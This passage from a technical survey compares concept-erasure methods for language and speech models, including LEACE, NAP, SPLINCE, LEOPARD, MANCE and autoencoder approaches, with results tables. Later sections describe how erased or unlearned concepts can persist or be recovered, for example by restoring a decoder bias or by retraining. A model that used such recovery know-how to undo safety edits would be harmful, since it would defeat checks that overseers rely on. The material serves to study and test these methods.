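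The researchers then removed part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. They fitted LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited vectors to the next layer and fitted it again, continuing through the model. They call this procedure concept scrubbing. The table shows each model's loss at predicting text, in bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) deletes directions by orthogonal projection, as mean projection does for two classes.

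| Treatment | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Deleting random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word-piece frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models depend on the directions that encode parts of speech. LEACE did much less damage than SAL, but both Pythia models still did worse after it than a predictor that uses no context. A model that had lost only information about parts of speech should do better than that, so scrubbing probably damaged other abilities too.

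### NAP and LEACE on the same vectors

LEACE and NAP both use a matrix to delete directions, but they choose the directions by different criteria and can choose completely different ones. However, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fairness in speech AI, describes NAP as "the same operation" as LEACE, long used in speaker verification.

Suppose voice vectors have three coordinates. The first varies between sessions with variance 9, for reasons unrelated to the phone. The second is −1 for a landline or +1 for a mobile, plus noise with variance 0.04. The third depends only on the speaker. Each speaker uses both types of phone equally often.

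The within-speaker variances are 9, 1.04 and 0, so NAP with a corank of 1 deletes the first coordinate. The landline and mobile averages differ only on the second coordinate, so LEACE, fitted with phone labels, deletes that one.

| | Untreated | NAP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate deleted | None | First | Second |
| Error of the best linear rule for the phone | About 1 in 3.5 million | About 1 in 3.5 million | 50% |
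| Remaining within-speaker variance | 10.04 | 1.04 | 9 |

After NAP, the phone can be identified from the vector as well as before, because the two phones are ten standard deviations of noise apart on the second coordinate. But NAP is better than LEACE for verification, because it removes about 90% of the variation between recordings of the same speaker, compared with about 10% for LEACE. A large drop in the EER after NAP is therefore weak evidence that the channel information has been removed.

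Giving NAP channel labels wouldn't change which direction it removes. The original version of NAP averages the squared differences between recordings from different phones, and this average is 18 on the first coordinate and 4.08 on the second. LEACE averages each phone's recordings before squaring the differences, so the session variation cancels out. Increasing NAP's corank to 2 would remove the phone's effect too, but real vectors may have dozens of session directions with more variance than the channel.

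### When the speaker and the channel are correlated

In that example, LEACE removed the phone information without harming the speaker coordinate because the two were unrelated. Suppose instead that speakers with high values on the speaker coordinate, the third, mostly use mobiles, so that its correlation with phone type is 0.8. If the coordinate has variance 1, mobile recordings average +0.8 on it and landline recordings average −0.8. A linear probe could then identify the phone type from the third coordinate even if we deleted the second.

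The averages now differ along (0, 1, 0.8), and LEACE has to delete that direction. Of the last two coordinates, only one combination survives:

t = x₃ − 0.8x₂.

Its covariance with the phone is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, as the theorem requires. But its correlation with the speaker coordinate is only 0.58, so it explains 34% of the variance between speakers. If the correlation between speaker and phone were 0.5, the figure would be 74%.

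The erasure also makes the speaker's value depend on the phone. When someone switches from a landline to a mobile, x₂ rises by 2 and t falls by 1.6, which is more than one standard deviation of the differences between speakers. The original third coordinate wouldn't have changed. A linear model can't predict the phone from the whole set of edited vectors, but anyone who knows the speaker can now work it out from t.

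He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for a binary task and a binary concept that are associated. Suppose the average of a linear score depends only on the task label, and is a for positive cases and b for negative ones. If positive cases make up a fraction π₁ of one concept group and π₀ of the other, the groups' average scores differ by

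(π₁ − π₀)(a − b).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If π₁ and π₀ differ, a must equal b, so the average score is the same for both task labels. Any linear score that remains useful must therefore carry information about the concept among cases with the same task label.

He and colleagues measured the conflict on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. They compared LEACE with their own variant, which equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

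| What the classifier detects | Original vectors | LEACE | Variant within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE badly harmed the linear detector, but hid the tube no better than the variant did among patients with the same diagnosis. A standard check would have missed this, because a linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, scored exactly 0.5. The variant's advantage depends on a strong association. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, its overall benefit for the task wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

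In speaker verification, the corresponding approach is to compare phones within each speaker. In the three-coordinate example, this deletes the second coordinate and keeps the third. The phone can still be partly predicted, but only because knowing the speaker helps predict it.

### Keeping the task's covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed another remedy, SPLINCE. It adds a second condition to LEACE's:

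PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY,

where Y is the label for the main task. The edit must remove all covariance with the concept and keep all covariance with the task. This is possible unless the two point in the same direction.

In the correlated example, with the speaker coordinate as Y, SPLINCE still keeps only t. LEACE shrinks t's covariance with the speaker, so SPLINCE multiplies t by about 2.8 to restore that covariance. This also multiplies the noise and the effect of changing phones, so the correlation with the speaker stays at 0.58.

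Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, an invertible linear map connects their outputs, so a linear classifier trained from scratch without regularisation makes the same predictions on either output. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE are therefore interchangeable for training such a classifier when the concept has two classes. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between LEACE and SPLINCE.

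The choice matters when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in large language models. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and measured whether the models continued sentences about workers with "he" or "she". The researchers wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but keep facts, such as waitresses being women. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

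| Model | Type of score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE kept more of the effect of facts, but the odds ratio for facts still rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues warn that SPLINCE can distort vectors considerably and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

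### Gender in speech recognisers

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) applied LEACE to speech models in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*. They used concept scrubbing to remove gender from every layer of two speech recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They tested the recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks like those used to train them, and on TIMIT, recordings of Americans with various dialects reading sentences aloud. The table gives word error rates.

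| Recogniser | Test speech | Original | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| Wav2Vec2 | TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| HuBERT | LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which is true for Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. They didn't test random directions for comparison, so we can't tell whether HuBERT uses gender to recognise words or is just sensitive to having its vectors edited at every layer.

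The early layers undid the erasure. Linear probes identified gender at near-chance accuracy from the edited vectors going into each layer, but almost perfectly from the early layers' outputs. A nonlinear probe could also detect gender in the edited vectors, so the early layers had evidently converted the remaining nonlinear information back into a linear form. The last two layers did not recover gender.

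To find out why, Krishnan and colleagues probed ten evenly spaced frames from each recording. In the early layers, gender was present throughout the recording. In the final layers, linear probes could predict gender well from the first and last frames but performed close to chance on those in between. Many of these end frames contain silence, so the model may use them to store information about the whole recording.

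Accent seems harder to separate from the words. Lin, Tsai and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Parekh that partly removed accent directions from a speech recogniser. Both the overall word error rate and the gap between accents went up.

### Labels hidden in a projected dataset

LEACE and mean projection make the averages exactly equal only on the data used to fit them. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) shows that this exact equality can expose the labels when someone fits a projection to a whole dataset and publishes the edited vectors.

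Suppose that after mean projection, classes A and B both average 0 along some direction, and A's three vectors lie at −3, 1 and 2. Leaving out the vector at 2 changes A's average to −1. That vector is now closer to B's average than to A's, so a classifier that picks the nearest average misclassifies it. Johansson proves that this happens to every vector except one exactly at its class average. Someone who knows the other labels can therefore recover the missing label by reversing the classifier's prediction.

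INLP had a similar effect on product reviews labelled by sentiment. Cross-validated accuracy fell well below the 50% expected by chance, and vectors tended to have neighbours with the opposite label. Johansson then tried to recover the labels without knowing any of them, by dividing the vectors into two groups so that those within each group were as unlike each other as possible. This often reproduced the original classes perfectly, especially when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were examples. It could even recover random labels unrelated to the original vectors, because the projection had added information about those labels to the data.

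Measures of the difference between whole groups can miss label information that remains after erasure. The maximum mean discrepancy between positive and negative reviews fell with each round of INLP, even as the labels became easier to recover. A below-chance probe score after erasure suggests that the eraser was fitted to the vectors being probed.

Fitting the projection on separate data avoids this problem, but the averages of the new vectors are then only approximately equal. He and colleagues show that, after whitening, the squared difference remaining between the averages in new data grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of training examples. In their tests on faces, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images after LEACE, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

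## What linear erasure leaves readable, 2022 to 2026

LEACE ensures that no linear predictor of the erased concept can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear functions of the cleaned vectors, such as a neural network trained on them or the model's own later layers. Anyone who has the model's weights can also change those weights.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how well a neural network can recover a concept after LEACE has been used to remove it. They took vectors from the middle layers of 13 language models and erased one of three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, or sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). They then trained a new network with 128 hidden units to predict the erased concept. On average, it was 18.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common class. Its accuracy was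 within half a point of that baseline in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

A quadratic probe is a linear probe on a longer vector that also contains the squares and products of the coordinates. We could guard against quadratic probes by computing the longer vector and erasing the concept linearly from that. Kernels make this practical because a kernel is a formula, such as (xᵀy + c)², that gives the dot product of two longer vectors without computing either of them. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, used kernels to extend the game between a linear predictor and a projection to nonlinear predictors.

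The projected features may not correspond to any ordinary vector. For example, if a vector has one coordinate x, its longer version contains x and x², and a projection can change one without changing the other to match. A kernel eraser therefore has to find an ordinary vector whose features are close to the projected ones, so its protection is only approximate.

Guarding against one kernel may not guard against another. Suppose channel A gives −1 and 1 equally often, while channel B gives 2 in 20% of recordings and −½ in the rest. Both channels have mean 0 and variance 1, so no quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. But the average of x³ is 0 for A and 1.5 for B, so a cubic predictor can beat it. A lookup table identifies the channel every time, because the two channels never produce the same value.

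Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues found no single kernel whose features contained all the information about gender. They concluded that it is hard to protect against every nonlinear adversary at once.

### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to match whole distributions with an orthogonal projection, the same kind of edit as NAP. They used a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), whose features include every power of the coordinates. With this kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Their method, LEOPARD, works as follows:

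1. Choose how many directions r to keep, and start with a matrix U that has r orthonormal columns.
2. Multiply the training vectors by UUᵀ and measure the discrepancy between the concept's classes, using five kernel widths σ.
3. Adjust U by gradient descent to reduce the discrepancy plus a penalty γ‖UᵀU − I‖², which keeps the columns nearly orthonormal. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection that keeps r directions.

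This procedure left some linear information behind, so a "cascaded" version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on BERT's 768-coordinate vectors for the online biographies. They compared it with FaRM and KRaM, which train neural networks to spread out the vectors within each class. They then trained new neural networks to predict gender and profession from the altered vectors.

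| Treatment | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing without the vector | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEACE deletes one direction to keep linear probes from predicting gender. LEOPARD had to delete 618 directions to bring a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender within 2.4 points of guessing, and accuracy at predicting profession fell by 14.5 points.

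The ranking also depends on how we measure what remains. Saillenfest and Lemberger computed the description length of the gender labels, the number of bits needed to transmit them using a probe. It is longer when gender is harder for the probe to learn. FaRM's description length was 237 kilobits, compared with 194 for LEOPARD with 50 directions, so FaRM looks better on this measure, though it looks worse on accuracy. A probe may learn gender slowly from FaRM's vectors and still predict it more accurately in the end.

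LEOPARD did less well at removing race from vectors for tweets. Even when it kept only 15 directions, a new network predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both lowered race accuracy to 53.7% while keeping sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a linear map may have to delete a large subspace when the model encodes the concept nonlinearly.

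### MANCE

Avitan and colleagues start from the idea that vectors computed from real text fill only a small, curved part of the space. They expect an edit to do less damage if it stays within that part. MANCE repeats these steps for 60 rounds:

1. Every eight rounds, train a neural network from scratch to predict the concept from the current vectors.
2. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the original vectors and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
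3. Compute the gradient of the network's prediction and keep only the part along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Subtract a multiple of the vector's component along the resulting direction. The multiple averaged about 29 in the experiments, but each step moves the vector by at most a tenth of its average distance from its neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions along which the classes' covariances differ most. The table shows how accurately a new network predicted each concept from Mistral 7B's vectors.

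| Concept | More common class | LEACE | LEACE plus two covariance directions | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 55.1% | 92.0% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 85.1% | 81.5% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 82.5% | 81.1% | 50.9% |

After LEACE, sycophancy in this model resembled the two channels with equal means and unequal spreads. A nonlinear probe could identify it almost as well as before LEACE, but not after two more directions were deleted. Gender and safety took more complicated forms, and the probe could still identify them until the gradient steps were applied.

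In 35 of the 39 combinations, MANCE++ brought the probe's accuracy within half a point of always guessing the majority class, with at most 10 points of damage to a related task such as predicting profession. When Avitan and colleagues let similar steps go in any direction, the probe stayed 6 to 10 points above that baseline on average, even counting only the cases with acceptable damage.

These results may overstate how well the method works. Avitan and colleagues report the round in which the probe's test accuracy was closest to that of always guessing the majority class, and choosing among many rounds this way favours those in which the probe happened to fail.

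Their figures also include a case where the probe missed information. In Gemma 3 12B, it predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after LEACE, exactly the majority rate. After the researchers also deleted the two covariance directions, its accuracy rose to 60.6%. Deleting directions can't add information about the people in the test set, so some classifier must be able to do about that well on the LEACE vectors too. A score exactly at the majority rate may only mean that the probe gave the same answer for everyone.

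### Rebuilding the vector without the concept

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, don't try to keep the cleaned vector close to the original. An encoder e turns each vector x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder d rebuilds x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c),

averaged over the training data. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a kernel measure of dependence. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if z and c are independent. Because the decoder receives c separately, the encoder doesn't have to store it in z. Noé and colleagues had given their decoder the speaker's sex for the same reason, but they relied on an adversary to remove it from the code. HSIC needs no adversary, so no classifier can fall behind the encoder.

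On BERT's vectors for the biographies, a new network predicted gender with about 56% accuracy and profession with about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator, an earlier kernel method, kept profession accuracy at only about 56%, or 61% when it could train on profession labels. Gender was harder to remove from LLaMA 3.2 1B's vectors. Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but their probe still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy.

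They then tried other kinds of probe on the codes made from BERT's vectors. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel draws smooth curved boundaries, while a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the labels of similar training examples. Each cell gives accuracy on the concept (gender in the biographies, race in the tweets), then accuracy on the task.

| Probe | Biographies, profession | Tweets, mention of a user | Tweets, sentiment |
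|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 53.7%, about 30% | 50.1%, 50% | 63.1%, 54.6% |
| Neural network, four layers | 55.6%, 73.3% | 52.9%, 69.1% | 64.1%, 67.2% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3%, 75.4% | 56.0%, 70.7% | 63.8%, 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8%, 74.8% | 57.3%, 70.3% | 62.4%, 62.1% |

No probe was best in every case. On the tweets labelled by mention, nearest neighbours beat the majority guess for race by 7.2 points and the neural network beat it by only 2.8, so testing with the network alone would have missed most of the leak.

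Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a classifier. They computed HSIC on held-out data, shuffled the concept labels 500 times and checked whether the real value was unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. If the codes were independent of race, about one test in 20 would give a false alarm. On the mention data, they found dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of 20 samples of 2,000, and 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. With unedited BERT vectors, they found dependence in every test. The method therefore removed most of the dependence on race but didn't reach zero mutual information.

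A probe can also miss information that a simple transformation would expose. Simai and colleagues trained new probes to detect toxic prompts from the states of Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy was 86.8% on the original states and 71.3% after MiMiC, an invertible map that matches class means and covariances. When they undid the map and trained a new probe, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Accuracy was 77.1% after their own method, which produces a 512-number code that can't be inverted. MiMiC therefore hid toxicity better than their method only from an attacker who didn't know the map.

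### How much can survive perfect erasure

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much of a representation can survive if all information about the concept must go. Let X be the original vector, C the concept and Z a cleaned vector computed from X. Simai and colleagues give a short derivation of the limit. By the chain rule for mutual information,

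I(X, C; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C).

The left side equals I(X; Z), because Z depends on C only through X. Perfect erasure makes I(C; Z) zero. The last term can't exceed H(X | C), the uncertainty about X that remains once we know C. Therefore

I(X; Z) ≤ H(X | C).

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also studied which data distributions and erasure functions make it possible to reach the limit. Suppose channel A produces the vectors a and b equally often, and channel B produces c and d equally often. If we replace a and c with 1, and b and d with 2, the result is independent of the channel and keeps one bit, which is the maximum possible.

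Now suppose channel B produces c 90% of the time and d only 10%. The limit falls to 0.73 bits, but no fixed rule can keep any information, because a rule that separates a from b splits channel A's recordings in half, and no rule can split channel B's recordings in half.

A randomized rule solves the problem. It replaces a with 1 and d with 3. It replaces b with 2 four times in five and with 3 otherwise, and c with 1 five times in nine and with 2 otherwise. Both channels then produce 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Anyone who knows both the output and the channel can work out the original vector, so the rule keeps the full 0.73 bits.

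Simai and colleagues prove that their fixed encoder reaches the limit if the decoder's reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept. They assume that the original vector combines the concept with other content that is independent of it, which rules out the 90:10 example. Real concepts often violate this assumption. Gender, for example, is correlated with profession. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made one of three content coordinates increasingly dependent on the concept. A probe for the concept stayed at chance, but the code lost more and more of that coordinate while keeping the other two.

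### What later layers can rebuild

Later layers can't recover a concept if they receive only the edited vector and that vector is independent of the concept. Linear erasure usually doesn't make the vector independent, because nonlinear information about the concept remains. A later layer can turn this information back into a linear signal, as Krishnan and colleagues saw with gender in speech recognisers.

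Editing one vector in a transformer also fails the second condition, because each layer has a separate vector for every word piece, and attention copies information between these vectors. Take the sentence "The nurse said she was tired." If we delete gender from the vector for "nurse" at layer 5, the vector for "she" still contains it. In BERT, attention copies information in both directions, so layer 6 can copy gender from "she" back to "nurse". In a model where attention copies information only from left to right, gender can't return to "nurse" from "she", but it can still reach "tired".

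Simai and colleagues edited the final layer of a language model because, they noted, later attention partly undoes edits to earlier layers. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) likewise suggests, though only as a possible explanation, that later layers of models like BERT can partly correct a disturbed layer by attending to undisturbed positions.

Later layers can rebuild an erased concept, so concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer procedure from *LEACE*, edits every position and fits each eraser to the output of the already edited layers. An eraser fitted to the unedited model could leave a linear signal, because edits to earlier layers may change the class averages. Even with scrubbing, each layer can still use nonlinear information about the concept before the next edit.

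During text generation, an edit at one layer has to run again at every step, because the layers below it still process each new word as usual. Simai and colleagues did this with their autoencoder, and the text became unusable. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the states without changing the concept did similar damage, so the problem was inaccurate reconstruction.

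They had more success when they kept the original state h and added only the difference between two reconstructions:

h′ = h + β[d(z, c′) − d(z, c)],

where c is the original concept value, c′ the desired one and β the strength of the change. With β = 1, the average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity was 3.81. This changes what the model writes without first removing the concept from its state.

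### Why voice vectors are different

A voice vector is usually the last representation before scoring. Cosine scoring or PLDA compares it directly with another voice vector, so no later attention layer can recover the deleted information from elsewhere in the recording.

Engineers can also retrain PLDA on the cleaned vectors, so it doesn't matter much if those vectors differ from the originals. But a language model's later layers are fixed, so its edited vectors have to resemble the originals. A 512-number code might be fine for a voice vector, but it can't replace a state inside a language model without a very accurate decoder.

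Channel information that survives linear erasure can still affect speaker verification, even if no later layer rebuilds the channel, because PLDA scores contain squares and products. With the earlier PLDA direction (ρ = 0.8), pairs of different speakers average a score of −1.3 when both use the linearly guarded channel with standard deviation 1, and −15.5 when both use the one with standard deviation 3. Same-speaker pairs average 0.5 on both channels if their correlation is also 0.8.

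The difference also disappears when a voice vector feeds another network. For example, a speech synthesiser later took in vectors that Noé and colleagues' method had altered to hide the speaker's sex. Like a language model's layers, a synthesiser can apply nonlinear processing to whatever remains in the vector.

### Hidden behind a bias

Someone who can change a model's weights may recover a concept that its outputs no longer reveal. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to trace every feature. Its input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time. An encoder compresses them to four numbers, h = Ex, and a decoder tries to rebuild them:

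x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the main experiments, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions in the compressed space. Samanta and colleagues wanted the network to stop reporting B but continue to report A.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input with B scores higher than one without it, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5. The table shows averages over 30 networks.

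| Treatment | AUROC for B | Mean squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| LEACE on the compressed vector | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Training the decoder to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

LEACE hid B from the output but more than doubled the error for A, because A and B share one direction. If their directions had a cosine of ρ between −1 and 1, a linear map could delete B and keep A exactly, but it would stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 2.3 for a cosine of −0.9 and 7.1 for −0.99. At −1, no linear map can delete B and keep A. Other networks learned nearly opposite directions without being forced to, in 5% of training runs when A and B appeared independently and in 48% when they never appeared together.

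Suppressing B in the decoder avoids the damage to A but leaves B in the compressed vector. Suppose B's score before ReLU is 0.5m + b, where m is B's size and ranges from 0.2 to 1. If training lowers the bias b to −1, every score lies between −0.9 and −0.5, and ReLU sets them all to zero. Raising b back to 0 restores scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

Samanta and colleagues tried this on 100 networks by restoring only B's original bias. The average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the networks detected 35.5% of inputs containing B. The recovery was incomplete because the other features also affect B's score.

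A recovery test needs inputs that lack the concept as well as inputs that have it, because a larger output alone doesn't prove recovery. When Samanta and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, B's output grew, but the AUROC was 0.159 because the networks now responded more strongly to A than to B.

### Training the encoder too

The compressed vector still contained B in those experiments because Samanta and colleagues had frozen the encoder. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, its weights for B shrank to about 1% of their original length. Restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501), and a new linear probe on the compressed vector scored 0.511, down from 0.867.

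A probe made of boosted decision trees, which can learn nonlinear rules, still reached an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. Much of that score probably came from the 21% of inputs in which the other 15 features were all absent. In those inputs, the compressed vector is exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it. Recognising just those cases would give an AUROC of about 0.69. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the vector's original typical size, the trees' AUROC fell to 0.502.

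The encoder also shrank B when the training loss covered only the other 15 outputs. The linear probe then scored 0.508 and the trees 0.718. Because B was independent of the other features, its contribution to the compressed vector could only disturb their reconstruction, so the encoder reduced the error by shrinking that contribution.

The same mechanism may help explain why adding noise to the training data of x-vector networks made the type of noise harder to predict from their vectors. Noise unrelated to the speaker interferes with speaker classification, so training pushes the network to reduce its effect on the vectors. But once that effect is too weak to hurt classification much, training puts little pressure on the network to remove the rest.

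### Retraining language models

Changing a language model's weights to suppress a concept may leave much of the computation in its earlier layers intact. Billa compared models before and after 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, and in all but one, the representations changed more in layers nearer the output. The last layer accounted for about 41% of the measured change in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2 medium. Billa didn't test training meant to make models forget. If that training follows the same pattern, the earlier layers may still compute the concept, just as the earlier layers of a voice encoder can still compute channel information that the last layer hides.

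Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget particular facts or abilities. Researchers retrain models afterwards to look for traces of what was meant to be forgotten. Samanta and colleagues cite several experiments from 2026 on whether behaviour and internal signals return after unlearning, and conclude that both can still be recoverable.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that the models couldn't have worked out from those. They tested on separate facts because retraining could have taught the models the first set again. Most of the lost accuracy returned, so the weights must still have contained information about the other facts.

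If the facts don't return, that is weaker evidence, because other training data or a longer run might still recover them.
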